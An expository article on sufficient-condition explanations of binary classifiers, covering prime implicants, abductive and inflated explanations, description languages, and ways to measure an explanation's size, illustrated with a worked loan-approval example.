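# Sufficient-Condition Explanations of Binary Classifiers: Choosing the Subset and Its Features

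## What is a sufficient-condition explanation of a positive output?

A binary classifier is a function that sorts inputs into two classes, usually written 1 (positive) and 0 (negative). Spam filters, medical screening tools and credit-approval systems are examples. Each input is a list of values, one for each feature. A feature is a recorded property, such as an applicant's income, a test result or the brightness of one pixel. Engineers usually build the classifier by fitting a model to past data. The model is often a neural network, or it may combine the votes of a few hundred decision trees, and its calculations are too complex for a person to follow. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain why such a model gave a particular output.

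A sufficient-condition explanation of a positive output states something true of the input that guarantees the output. For example, a loan applicant might be told, "You have a stable job and good credit, and every applicant with a stable job and good credit gets the loan." This describes a group of possible applicants that includes the person asking, and the classifier approves everyone in the group. In terms of sets, the explanation specifies a subset of the inputs that the classifier labels positive, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the subset.

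Sufficient-condition explanations are attractive because of this guarantee. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) argues that the most popular explanation methods are not rigorous and often give logically unsound results. In one of his examples, the same explanation fits both an approved loan application and a declined one, so an applicant who reads it still doesn't know why the bank approved the loan.

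### A loan classifier with four features

Suppose a bank's classifier uses four yes/no features, each worded so that 1 is good news for the applicant: stable job, good credit, high income, no debt. It approves anyone who has (stable job and good credit) or (high income and no debt), and it declines everyone else. Four yes/no features allow 2⁴ = 16 different inputs. The classifier approves these seven:

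| Stable job | Good credit | High income | No debt | Has job and credit | Has income and no debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |

The top row is applicant A, who has all four advantages. "Stable job and good credit" explains A's approval. The condition leaves income and debt open, so 2 × 2 = 4 inputs satisfy it: (1,1,1,1), (1,1,1,0), (1,1,0,1) and (1,1,0,0), in the column order of the table. All four are among the seven approved inputs. "High income and no debt" also explains A's approval, because the four inputs that satisfy it are all approved.

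Removing a feature from either pair breaks the guarantee. If only the stable job is fixed, for example, the input could be (1,0,0,0), which the classifier declines. A *sufficient reason* is a set of the instance's own feature values that guarantees the output and from which no value can be removed without breaking the guarantee. A has exactly two sufficient reasons, {job, credit} and {income, no debt}. A pair that takes one value from each does not guarantee the output. For example, {job, income} allows (1,0,1,0), which the classifier also declines. Any three of A's values include one of the two sufficient reasons, so the remaining value can be removed.

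### The definition, with and without an instance

Write f for the classifier and x for the instance, meaning the particular input whose output someone wants to understand. The *positive set* P contains every input z with f(z) = 1. A *condition* φ is a statement about feature values that each input either satisfies or fails, and S(φ) is the set of inputs that satisfy it. Then φ explains the output f(x) = 1 when

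x ∈ S(φ) ⊆ P.

The membership half requires the instance to satisfy the condition φ. The inclusion half requires every input that satisfies φ to be in the positive set, which makes φ a *sufficient condition*. This covers all combinations of feature values, including ones that no real applicant has ever had, so a single input that satisfies φ and gets a 0 shows that φ is not sufficient. Inclusion also rules out any explanation that fits both an approval and a refusal. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) prove in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* that if two inputs share a sufficient reason, the classifier must give them the same output.

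Without the requirement that the instance satisfy the condition, the definition becomes global and describes only the classifier. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, define this form almost exactly as above: a condition is a global sufficient reason for a class when the set of inputs satisfying it is a subset of the inputs that the classifier puts in that class. In the loan example, "high income and no debt" guarantees approval for any applicant who satisfies it, but it does not explain the approval of applicant B, with values (1,1,0,0), because B meets neither part of it. Liu and Lorini, in *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021), distinguish the two forms in the same way but also require that no part of the condition be redundant. An irredundant sufficient condition is a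 property of the classifier as a whole, and it becomes a local explanation when the actual instance satisfies it.

In the local form, the membership requirement rules out contradictions, because no instance satisfies one. The global form drops this requirement. "Has a stable job and does not have a stable job" describes the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so it counts as a global sufficient reason for both approval and refusal. Calautti and colleagues accept this and note that such a condition gives no useful information.

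"Global" has a different meaning in some neighbouring papers. In 2024, Bassan, Amir and Katz used "global sufficient reason" for a set of features that determines the output for every input, whatever values those features take. In the loan example, that set must contain all four features, because each of them changes the outcome for some applicant. This set shows which features the classifier depends on, but not which values lead to a yes. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) uses a probabilistic version of the same idea and scores a single feature set by how consistently the model behaves within each region the set defines. Under this version too, income alone can be adequate for one applicant but score poorly as a global explanation.

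### Why inclusion is too weak a test

Applicant A is one of seven members of the positive set, so 2⁶ = 64 subsets of that set contain A, one for each way of keeping or leaving out the other six inputs. Each of the 64 passes the test x ∈ S(φ) ⊆ P under some suitably contrived φ.

The smallest subset contains only A. Its description, "has a stable job, good credit, high income and no debt", tells A that the bank approves people exactly like A, which is true but doesn't generalise to anyone else. The largest subset is the whole positive set, described by "(job and credit) or (income and no debt)", which is the classifier's own rule. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, calls this answer trivial because everyone in the class would get the same one. He also shows why it is hard to exclude. If an explanation only has to fit the instance, guarantee the output and be as general as possible,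 the formula for the entire class is always the best answer.

One remedy he discusses is to build the explanation only from the instance's own feature values, joined with any combination of "and" and "or". The most general condition of that form is the *complete reason*, which is the instance's sufficient reasons joined with "or". This remedy works for applicant B, whose complete reason, "job and credit", covers four of the seven positive inputs. It doesn't help with applicant A, who has every value that the bank's rule mentions, so A's complete reason is the bank's rule again. To rule out the whole positive set as an explanation for A, the explanation must be a single conjunction, a list of feature values that all hold together.

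Sometimes there is no subset between the instance alone and the whole positive set. Darwiche and Hirth give a small classifier with three yes/no features, X, Y and Z, that outputs 1 when Z holds and X and Y agree. Only two inputs are positive: the one where all three features hold and the one where only Z holds. For the first, the only sufficient reason is the full list of its values, because changing any one value flips the output. In such a case, repeating the classifier is probably the better explanation, since "Z holds and X and Y agree" is short and a person can use it. The objection to using the whole positive set applies when its description is as long and opaque as the model.

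For A there is plenty of middle ground, and three choices have to settle where in it to land.

One restriction is the description's wording. If it can only list A's feature values, 7 of the 64 subsets remain: those described by the two good pairs, the four triples and the full list. Descriptions that use ranges or comparisons between features would allow different subsets.

Explanations can also be compared by size, meaning the number of inputs they cover. Each pair covers 4 of the 16 inputs, each triple covers 2, and the full list covers 1, so a preference for general explanations leaves only the pairs. How to measure size is less obvious when features are numbers or when some inputs are far more common than others.

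The last is the features themselves. {job, credit} and {income, no debt} have the same wording and the same size, and they have no feature in common. Nothing in the definition favours either. Which one the bank should give A depends on what A wants to do with it, and a person worried about losing their job has a clear reason to prefer the second. (A fourth decision, whether to tolerate a few exceptions inside the subset in return for a bigger one, arises only if the guarantee is negotiable.)

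### Where the idea comes from, and its many names

An *implicant* of a yes/no formula is a conjunction of values that guarantees the formula is true, and a *prime implicant* is one that loses this guarantee if any value is removed. W. V. Quine and Edward McCluskey used prime implicants in the 1950s to shorten logical formulas, and AI researchers later used them to diagnose faulty devices. A sufficient reason for a positive output is a prime implicant of the classifier that is also true of the instance.

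Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, applied the notion to learned classifiers and called it a *PI-explanation*, where PI stands for prime implicant. Their running example is a university admissions model with four yes/no features: work experience, first-time applicant, passed entrance exam and good grades. The model computes a probability for each applicant and admits those at 0.5 or above, which covers 6 of the 16 possible inputs. For an applicant with all four features, the probability is 0.9971 and the decision to admit has three PI-explanations: work experience and grades; work experience, first application and exam; and first application, exam and grades. None of these includes a probability, because Shih and colleagues first convert the model into a diagram with the same yes/no behaviour and then reason about the diagram.

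Another experiment used a model that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, the method produced 30 explanations, the shortest of which needed nine votes. So an irredundant explanation can be long, and the same output can have many of them.

Later in 2018, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva reached the same concept through abduction, the logical task of finding hypotheses that, together with a background theory, entail an observation. In their paper, *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, the theory is the classifier written as constraints, the observation is its output, and the candidate hypotheses are the instance's feature values. A minimal set of hypotheses that entails the output is an *abductive explanation*, which is the same as a PI-explanation for that instance. The approach works for any model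 that can be encoded as constraints for an automated solver, and the paper applied it to neural networks. The paper also distinguished two meanings of "minimal". In the weaker sense, a sufficient reason is minimal if no feature can be removed without losing sufficiency. A *smallest sufficient reason* has the fewest features of any sufficient reason, and is harder to find. In the admissions example, all three explanations are minimal in the weaker sense, but only the pair is smallest.

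Darwiche and Hirth introduced the term "sufficient reason" for PI-explanations in 2020, partly to accommodate related notions such as the complete reason. They prove that every decision has at least one sufficient reason. For a positive output, the instance's full list of feature values guarantees the output, so one can delete values until any further deletion would lose the guarantee. Both names are still in use, as is "abductive explanation". Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, list all three as synonyms, and add *weak* abductive explanation for a set of feature values that guarantees the output but may include unnecessary ones.

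The global form has a shorter history. A companion paper by Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025), describes an earlier notion, the *absolute explanation*, which Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proposed in 2019. It is a minimal set of feature values such that every input matching it falls in the class. For the loan classifier, the absolute explanations of approval are the same two pairs that A has, but they no longer refer to A. The paper on global sufficient reasons, which appeared at the 2026 conference on Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning, also requires every input that meets the condition to fall in the class, but its conditions may equate one feature with another as well as fix values. It also maximises the set of inputs that meet the condition, whereas the older definitions minimise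 the list of features. The rationale is that every sufficient condition underestimates the positive set, and the most informative one underestimates it least.

### Feature scores and contrastive explanations

Many explanation tools produce scores rather than conditions. Each score is meant to measure how much a feature contributed to the output. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) takes its two formulas from game theory, where they divide the credit for a joint result among players. Scores are good for ranking features, but they don't show which features are sufficient together. The loan rule treats A's four features symmetrically, so any score that gives interchangeable features equal credit must give all four the same number. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) describes a score equal to the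 fraction of sufficient reasons that contain a feature, which is one half for each of A's features. These scores can't distinguish {job, credit}, which guarantees a positive output, from {job, income}, which doesn't.

A *contrastive explanation*, which answers "why not the other outcome?", is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed so that the output flips. A would have to lose one advantage from each pair, so A has four contrastive explanations: job and income, job and no debt, credit and income, credit and no debt. In general, each contrastive explanation is a minimal set that shares a feature with every sufficient reason, and vice versa, a duality that Ignatiev and colleagues restate in their 2026 paper. A sufficient reason covers every input that shares the listed values, whereas a contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change to the listed features flips the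 output. If those features have many possible values, most changes may have no effect. An applicant the bank has declined will usually want a contrastive explanation.

### The missing mechanism

A sufficient condition does not describe what happened inside a neural network when it approved a loan. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that they work with the function from features to yes or no, which is the same however someone has implemented the classifier. If a printed table of sixteen rows replaced the bank's model and gave the same outputs, every explanation above would stay the same. "Because you have a stable job and good credit" describes which inputs go with which outputs, although it sounds like a report of what moved the model. This is a serious limitation for someone looking for a fault in the network's internals. A retrained model is also a new function, so the old guarantee lapses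 until someone checks it again.

Anyone with access to the model can test a sufficient condition by looking for a counterexample, whereas an account of the model's inner workings is often much harder to test. For the loan classifier, the search takes four queries. Checking every input soon becomes impractical as features are added, since thirty yes/no features already allow about a billion inputs.

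Claims about a classifier's behaviour can also expose discrimination, which matters to people outside the bank or the university. Darwiche and Hirth describe an admissions classifier that requires applicants to pass the entrance exam and to have at least one of a previous application, good grades, work experience or a rich hometown. Susan passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission doesn't depend on her hometown, because her exam and grades would get her in even if it were poor. But {exam, rich hometown} is also one of her sufficient reasons, and no value in a sufficient reason is redundant. There must therefore be an applicant who passed the exam and was refused, but who would get in if their hometown were rich instead of poor. One fair, favourable decision is thus enough to establish that the classifier discriminates by hometown, without anyone inspecting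 its internals.

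## What may the description say about the inputs?

Far too many subsets meet the inclusion requirement, and restricting the wording of the description is one way to narrow them down. Mullins (2019), in *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier*, calls a sufficient condition on its own unhelpful for this reason and also requires the region it describes to be simple to define. The points inside the region then share a property, which is the reason for the output.

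What counts as simple depends on the *description language*, the set of conditions an explanation may use. The languages below all refer to the features the classifier receives, which for an image are pixels rather than concepts such as "has whiskers".

### Fixed values, sets of values and ranges

The most restrictive language fixes some features at the instance's own values:

zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in a chosen set.

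"Stable job and good credit" fixes each feature it mentions to a single value, as does every sufficient reason. This restriction matters little for yes/no features, because the only alternative to fixing a value is to leave the feature free. It matters more when features have many values. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient's height, where an explanation that requires exactly 1.825 metres offers less insight than one that allows anything between 1.75 and 1.84 metres.

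A more permissive language gives each chosen feature a set Eᵢ of allowed values, which must include the instance's own:

zᵢ ∈ Eᵢ for every feature i in a chosen set.

*A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) describes a classifier that flags patients as susceptible to a disease. It flags an overweight patient aged 55 or over with blood type A. One sufficient reason is "55 or over and blood type A", but "55 or over and blood type A or B" also guarantees the output. The second condition covers more patients and shows that having type A specifically didn't matter much.

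Ji and Darwiche then compare this classifier with another that also flags the patient. When explanations only repeat the patient's own values, the two classifiers have identical sufficient reasons for the decision: age with blood type, and age with weight. Allowing sets of values reveals that the first classifier accepts blood types A and B but only the overweight category, while the second accepts types A and O, and either normal weight or overweight.

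A *general sufficient reason* is a condition that restricts each feature it uses to a set of values. It must guarantee the output, and adding a value to any of its sets must break that guarantee. In addition, no other condition that meets these two requirements may use a proper subset of its features. If every feature is yes/no, general sufficient reasons are the same as ordinary ones, because a set containing both values is no restriction.

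For ordered features, such as marks or incomes, the natural set is a range:

lᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every feature i in a chosen set.

An *inflated explanation*, as Izza and colleagues define it, takes the features of a sufficient reason and replaces each fixed value with a set or range that contains it. The output must still be guaranteed, and no set or range can be widened further without losing the guarantee. In one of their examples, a student's score is the larger of two numbers: the project mark, and a weighted average of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%). A score from 7 up to but not including 9 earns a B. A student with 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and 8 on the project gets a B, and "quiz = 5 and project = 8" is a sufficient reason. The inflated version is "quiz between 0 and 6.6, and project between 7 and 8.8". The project mark rules out anything lower than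 a B, and the low quiz mark rules out an A even with full marks on the exam and homework. (The exact quiz limit is just under 6.67. The algorithm moves in steps of 0.2.)

Allowing sets of values can greatly increase the number of inputs an explanation covers. Another classifier from Izza and colleagues has 18 possible inputs, formed from three age groups and six car colours. It predicts an accident risk for any junior or senior driver whose car is red, blue, green or black. For a junior driver with a red car, an explanation that fixes both values covers only that input. The inflated explanation, "junior or senior, with a red, blue, green or black car", covers all eight positive inputs. Izza and colleagues conclude that adults, and drivers of silver or white cars, pose no risk. That inference is valid only because this explanation covers every positive input. An inflated explanation usually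 leaves some positive inputs out, and then a person who doesn't satisfy it can't infer their output from that fact.

Widening is also possible outside toy examples. Izza and colleagues trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on 38 public datasets and found values to add on all but three.

### Comparing features with each other

Sets and ranges restrict each feature separately. Calautti and colleagues also allow a condition to equate two yes/no features or require them to differ:

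zᵢ = zⱼ or zᵢ ≠ zⱼ.

Their example for a bank is "stable employment, and debt status equals credit history". An applicant satisfies the second part by having both debt and good credit, or neither. The idea is that a good repayment record makes up for debt, and having no debt makes up for a poor record.

That condition isn't sufficient for the four-feature loan classifier, which declines an applicant whose only advantages are a stable job and no debt. Adding "high income" makes it sufficient. If the applicant has good credit and debt, the job and the credit are enough for approval. If the applicant has neither good credit nor debt, the high income and the absence of debt are enough. The resulting condition covers exactly two inputs, (1,1,1,0) and (1,0,1,1), again in the order job, credit, income, no debt. No list of fixed values describes only these two inputs, because they share just the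 stable job and the high income, and those two values also fit (1,0,1,0), which the bank declines.

So the richer language makes a new subset available, but that subset isn't necessarily better. The applicant (1,1,1,0) already has the explanation "stable job and good credit", which covers four inputs and is easier to understand.

*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* explains why the language does not allow unrestricted "or". With unrestricted "or", anyone can describe a classifier exactly by listing its positive inputs, but the list may be exponentially long in the number of features. An equality is a limited form of "or", because "debt status equals credit history" combines two alternatives in one short phrase. Allowing equalities still makes some of the search problems harder.

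### A classifier on two numbers

A geometric example shows the effect of the language. Suppose a classifier has two features, x and y, each a number from 0 to 10, and outputs 1 when x + y is at least 10. The possible inputs form a square of area 100. The positive set is the triangle on and above the line x + y = 10, which has area 50. The instance is (7, 7).

With fixed values, neither "x = 7" nor "y = 7" is sufficient alone, because the other feature could be 0. The only sufficient reason is "x = 7 and y = 7", which covers only a single point.

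Ranges do much better. A box lets x run from a to b and y from c to d. The smallest value of x + y in the box is a + c, at the bottom-left corner, so the box lies inside the positive set exactly when a + c ≥ 10. Raising b and d to 10 enlarges the box without moving that corner, so the largest box has width 10 − a and height 10 − c. These add up to 20 − (a + c), which is at most 10, so their product is greatest when both are 5. The largest box is therefore [5, 10] × [5, 10], with area 25, and it contains (7, 7).

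It is one of infinitely many inflated explanations for this instance. The lower limit for x can be any number a from 3 to 7, with 10 − a as the lower limit for y, and none of these boxes can be widened in any direction. The box at one extreme, [3, 10] × [7, 10], has area 21. So a box that can't be widened may be smaller than the largest one, and the box an algorithm returns depends on which feature it widens first.

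The definition has an odder consequence for the instance (10, 3). There "x = 10" guarantees a positive output whatever y is, so the sufficient reason leaves y out. But since y can then be 0, x can't drop below 10, and the inflated explanation is still "x = 10", a line segment with no area. The box [7, 10] × [3, 10] also contains the instance and has an area of 21, but the definition excludes it because it restricts y. Ji and Darwiche's requirement of a minimal set of features would exclude it too. They argue that an explanation with extra features attributes the output to more of the instance than necessary. That is reasonable for finding the values responsible for the output, but strange for someone who wants a general explanation.

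Joining several boxes with "or" covers more of the positive set, but no finite number of boxes covers all of it. A box inside the positive set can meet the line x + y = 10 only at its bottom-left corner, because every other point in the box has a larger sum, and the line contains infinitely many points of the positive set. The boxes also miss some area. The best arrangement of n boxes spaces their corners evenly along the line and leaves n + 1 triangles uncovered, each with two sides of length 10/(n + 1). The boxes then cover an area of 50 × n/(n + 1), which is 25 for one box, about 33 for two, and 45 for nine.

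"x + y is at least 10" covers all 50 with a single inequality. It also restates the classifier, which is fine for a rule this short, but a neural network can have a slanted or curved boundary that no short rule describes.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik et al., 2025) defines a space explanation as any logical formula that guarantees the class. The paper's tool builds these formulas from linear inequalities that can involve several features at once, such as 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 7.

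One test used a small network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical indicators. Explanations with fixed values used 8.1 conditions on average and let 38% of the features vary. Ranges used 9.3 conditions and let 79% vary. Linear inequalities let every feature vary, but an average explanation contained 51 of them, probably too many for a patient or doctor to read. Removing every redundant inequality cut the average to 6.4 but increased the time per explanation from 0.04 seconds to about 8 seconds. On two more complex networks, this removal timed out.

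A more expressive description didn't guarantee a more general explanation. Labbaf and colleagues compared regions described by ranges with regions described by linear inequalities, and neither contained the other. They got strictly larger regions by starting from a range-based explanation and loosening it, but describing those regions took 63.5 inequalities on average.

### Balls and the most explainable classifier

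Mullins chose a different shape for his explanations, the open ball, which contains every point closer than a distance r to some centre c:

‖z − c‖ < r.

The instance must lie in the ball but needn't be at its centre. In the two-number example, the largest ball inside the triangle is a disc with radius about 2.93 and centre near (7.07, 7.07). It contains (7, 7), and its area is about 27, slightly more than that of the best box. But "your values are within 2.93 of the point (7.07, 7.07)" is a much worse explanation for a person than "both your values are at least 5". Balls are not really more expressive than ranges, since neither shape can reproduce the other.

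Mullins uses balls because they allow a clean theorem. He measures an explanation by its radius and lets the features take any real values, so a ball can grow without limit. He then proves that the only classifiers with more than one label that give every point balls of unbounded radius are linear classifiers with the boundary removed. In such a classifier, a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) divides the space in two, and the points on the boundary get no label. These points must go unlabeled because every ball that contains one also contains points from both sides.

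We can see why linear classifiers have this property by extending the two-number classifier to the whole plane. If a ball is centred at (c, c), with c greater than 7, its centre is (c − 5)√2 from the line x + y = 10, so the ball stays on one side of the line for any radius up to that length. The instance (7, 7) is only (c − 7)√2 from the centre, so a ball that nearly reaches the line always contains it. Since c can be as large as we like, so can the radius.

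The converse is harder to prove. A larger ball has a flatter surface, and Mullins proves that if a point lies in balls of ever greater radius, those balls together cover an entire half-space with the point on its edge. So every label contains a half-space. Half-spaces from different labels can't overlap, so their edges must be parallel, and there can be at most two labels. Each label is a union of parallel half-spaces facing the same way, which is itself a half-space. No strip can separate the two labels, because it would belong to the removed set, which Mullins allows to contain only a negligible part of the space. A curved boundary fails on its inner side. For example, if the positive set is a disc of radius 3, no ball inside it can have a larger radius.

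The theorem fits the common view that linear classifiers are easy to explain, but supports it only weakly. A ball restricts every feature, so it does not select among them. A linear classifier with 10,000 features counts as perfectly explainable, even though each explanation would need a centre with 10,000 coordinates. The theorem also does not cover the original square, where no ball inside the positive set has a radius above 2.93.

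The radii also depend on the units. Converting one feature from dollars to cents turns the old balls into ellipsoids, even though the classifier treats everyone as before. A flat boundary stays flat, so the theorem still holds, but a comparison of finite radii may not. Radii can still be informative when the units are fixed. Mullins gives the example of a decision tree that has overfitted to accidents of its training data, where a point in a spurious pocket has a much smaller ball than another point with the same label.

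A later paper, *The Shape of Explanations* (Mullins, 2023), allows shapes other than balls. It defines an explanation scheme by a feature space, a shape of rule and a measure of size. A classifier is explainable under a scheme if every point has an explanation, apart from a negligible set such as the boundary. For numerical features, balls and boxes make the same classifiers explainable, because any point in a ball has a small box around it that fits inside the ball, and vice versa. The shape affects the size and readability of the explanations, but not whether they exist. Mullins notes that Anchors, LORE and two similar tools all return boxes.

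Mullins also advises using only rules that set limits on every unbounded feature, unless the user knows how likely different inputs are. If income has no maximum, "income above 50,000" and "income above 60,000" both describe regions of infinite volume, so comparing their volumes can't show that the first is more general. The drawback of requiring limits is that every explanation must then include all the unbounded features, whether or not they are relevant.

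### Wording that rules out any explanation

When an explanation fixes feature values, the instance's full list of values is always sufficient. Some other explanation languages have no such guarantee. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) considers inputs such as graphs, which are networks of nodes and links, and explanations whose condition is that the input contains a particular part. Suppose a classifier checks whether a graph is connected, meaning that a path of links joins every pair of nodes. Adding an isolated node to any connected graph produces a disconnected graph that still contains the whole original, so even the complete instance is not a sufficient explanation.

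Text has the same problem. "The film was good" is a positive review, but the negative review "nobody thought the film was good" contains it word for word. The paper proves that sufficient explanations exist for all inputs exactly when no input contains another with a different label.

Some definitions of a part rule out a sufficient explanation that others may allow. Suppose a classifier gives different labels to a chain of three nodes and a triangle. If a part may leave out individual links, the chain is part of the triangle, so no sufficient explanation of the chain exists. If a part must keep every link between its nodes, the chain is not part of the triangle, which removes this obstacle.

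## How large should the subset be?

Other things being equal, a larger subset makes an explanation more general. But different measures of size can rank the same two conditions in opposite orders.

### Four ways to compare sizes

The safest way to compare subsets is by inclusion, where one subset is larger than another if it contains all the same inputs and at least one more. For applicant A, {job, credit} is larger than {job, credit, no debt} because it also admits applicants with debt. Inclusion can't rank {job, credit} against {income, no debt}, because each pair covers inputs that the other misses. Both pairs are sufficient reasons, so both are maximal, meaning that no larger subset qualifies. Other instances have many more maximal subsets. The Republican in Shih and colleagues' experiment had 30, and the point (7, 7) in the two-number example has infinitely many maximal boxes.

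Giving each subset a number makes any two comparable. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) accept any measure that never falls when a subset gains inputs. The simplest is the number of inputs in the subset, which Calautti and colleagues use alongside inclusion. A's two pairs each cover 4 of the 16 inputs, so they tie. Counting works only if the number of inputs is finite, and it weights every input equally, from the most common combination to one that no applicant has ever had.

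For numerical features, volume replaces the count. Volume is less sensitive to units than the radius of Mullins's balls. Converting dollars to cents multiplies the volume of every box by 100, so the ranking stays the same. Nonlinear conversions can change the ranking. If an engineer records y² instead of y in the two-number example, the largest box inside the positive set starts at about x = 4.2 and y = 5.8, rather than at 5 and 5, even though every input is still classified the same way. The same can happen when a bank switches from income to the logarithm of income.

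Probability avoids this problem. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define the coverage of a rule as the probability that it applies to an input drawn from a chosen distribution. Below, "coverage" means this probability unless stated otherwise. Suppose that 80% of loan applicants have a stable job, 50% have good credit, 30% have a high income and 50% have no debt, and that the four features are independent. The coverage of a list of values is the product of their probabilities. The coverage of the whole positive set is 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.49, where we subtract 0.06 because the sum counts applicants with both pairs twice.

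| Condition | Inputs covered (of 16) | Coverage | Bits about the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole positive set | 7 | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Job, credit | 4 | 0.40 | 1.32 |
| Job, credit, no debt | 2 | 0.20 | 2.32 |
| Income, no debt | 4 | 0.15 | 2.74 |
| All four values | 1 | 0.06 | 4.06 |

Probability breaks the tie between the two pairs, and it can also reverse a ranking based on the number of inputs covered. {income, no debt} covers twice as many inputs as {job, credit, no debt} but fewer applicants. Probability can reverse a ranking by volume too. In the two-number example, suppose x is uniform and independent of y, and y is at least 5 in 70% of cases and at least 7 in 60%. Then the largest box, [5, 10] × [5, 10], has a coverage of 0.35, while the smaller box [3, 10] × [7, 10] has a coverage of 0.42.

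The drawback is that someone has to choose the distribution, and a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows which population it refers to. At a private bank where 90% of applicants have a high income and 80% have no debt, {income, no debt} would cover 72% of them and overtake {job, credit} without any change to the classifier. For tables of data, Ribeiro and colleagues use a set of real records. For text, they generate variants of the original sentence by swapping in similar words, so a text rule's coverage is the share of these generated sentences it applies to, not the share of real reviews.

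### What a large subset reveals

Coverage also determines how much a condition reveals about the input. Suppose a clerk learns only that an applicant has good credit. Half of all applicants do, so this rules out half the possibilities, which is one bit of information. In general, learning that an input satisfies a condition with coverage c gives

log₂(1/c) bits.

A stable job is common, so learning that A has one gives only 0.32 bits. Bits add up when features are independent, so job and credit together give 1.32 bits. High income is rarer and gives 1.74 bits, or 2.74 bits when combined with the absence of debt. A's full description gives 4.06 bits.

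Learning that the bank approved someone gives log₂(1/0.49) = 1.03 bits of information. No sufficient condition can give less, because it covers only inputs that the bank approves. {job, credit} exceeds this minimum by 0.29 bits, and A's full description exceeds it by 3.03 bits. The largest subset therefore reveals the least about the input while still fixing the output. An applicant who has to show the explanation to a landlord might prefer to reveal less.

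Calautti and colleagues call the largest sufficient conditions the most informative, meaning informative about the classifier. Someone who knows nothing about the bank's rule has 16 outputs to find out, each carrying one bit of information if every possible rule is equally likely. Learning that {job, credit} is sufficient settles four of them, whereas learning that A's full description is sufficient settles only one. So a larger subset gives more information about the classifier and less about the applicant. A already knows A's own values, so only the information about the classifier is new to A.

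The share of positive inputs that a condition covers is also useful. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) calls this share the probability of necessity. It is 0.40/0.49, or 82%, for {job, credit} and 31% for {income, no debt}. With exact guarantees, every condition has the same denominator, so the ranking is the same as for coverage, but the percentages are easier to interpret. The 82% means that most people who get a loan from this bank have a stable job and good credit.

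### The case for a large subset

In their 2025 paper, Izza and colleagues aim to give a person only one explanation for a decision. They argue that the most general explanation applies most broadly and is therefore the most likely to seem sensible. An explanation with high coverage does apply broadly, as long as the distribution matches the people it is for. But whether it seems sensible depends on what the reader already believes about loans or diseases. In medicine, a sufficient condition that includes an obscure blood marker could cover half of all patients and still seem arbitrary.

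Mullins treats coverage as a measure of a reason's strength, so the small ball in his overfitted decision tree indicates a weak reason for the label.

But a region can also be small for harmless reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues note that inputs near the decision boundary, and inputs from very rare classes, may need very specific conditions. In one of their examples, an income model predicts that a man earns more than $50,000, with a probability of only 0.57. The explanation lists nine of his twelve feature values, because almost any change would flip the prediction. It shows that he is a borderline case, but a reader learns little from it about anyone else.

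A large region doesn't prove that a reason is good either. If a bank approved everyone with a stable job, "stable job" would cover 80% of applicants, making it a very strong reason in Mullins's sense, but the bank might still lose a lot of money. Mullins accepts that a classifier's explainability need not reflect whether it has learned correctly. Judging whether a reason is a good one for lending takes evidence other than coverage.

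People who debug models have the clearest need for general explanations. *VINE* (2019) points out that a data scientist can't realistically debug a model by reading explanations of 10 random records out of 100,000. It recommends "regional" explanations, which describe behaviour shared by a significant part of the input space. Developers can also combine several explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with their tool, Anchors, whose rules allow a small share of exceptions. On data about re-arrest after prison, a random rule covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten rules chosen to maximise their combined coverage covered about 50%. For a developer, ten medium-sized subsets are probably more useful than the single largest one.

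### Reasons to prefer a smaller one

A smaller subset may be more relevant to the person's own case. In the two-number example, the largest box containing the instance (3, 8) is [3, 10] × [7, 10], with area 21, and the instance lies on its left edge. This box guarantees a positive output for the distant point (10, 10) but not for (2.9, 8), although the classifier accepts both. The box [2.5, 10] × [7.5, 10] has a smaller area, 18.75, but leaves a margin of 0.5 below each of the instance's values. It is more useful to someone whose values might fall slightly. Similarly, A's {income, no debt} is more useful if the job is at risk, despite its lower coverage.

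Another objection is that large subsets tend to contain unrealistic inputs. In one example, Izza and colleagues widen a patient's height of 1.82 metres to a range from 1.80 to 2.50. Almost nobody is taller than 2.2 metres, yet heights above that make up 43% of the range. This is a good objection to measuring size by volume, but it has much less force against measuring it by probability, because extending the range to heights that nobody has adds nothing to the coverage. Whether the guarantee should have to hold for inputs that can't occur is a separate problem, which depends on the constraints between features.

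Brevity is a weaker argument for small subsets than it appears. If an explanation only lists feature values, deleting one makes it both shorter and more general. Ribeiro and colleagues rely on this when they note that short rules are likely to have higher coverage. A shorter list can still be less general when neither list contains the other, as with {income, no debt} and {job, credit, no debt}. Brevity and generality conflict more seriously in more expressive languages. The enlarged regions of Labbaf and colleagues needed dozens of inequalities, and it is reasonable to accept a smaller region in exchange for an explanation a patient can read.

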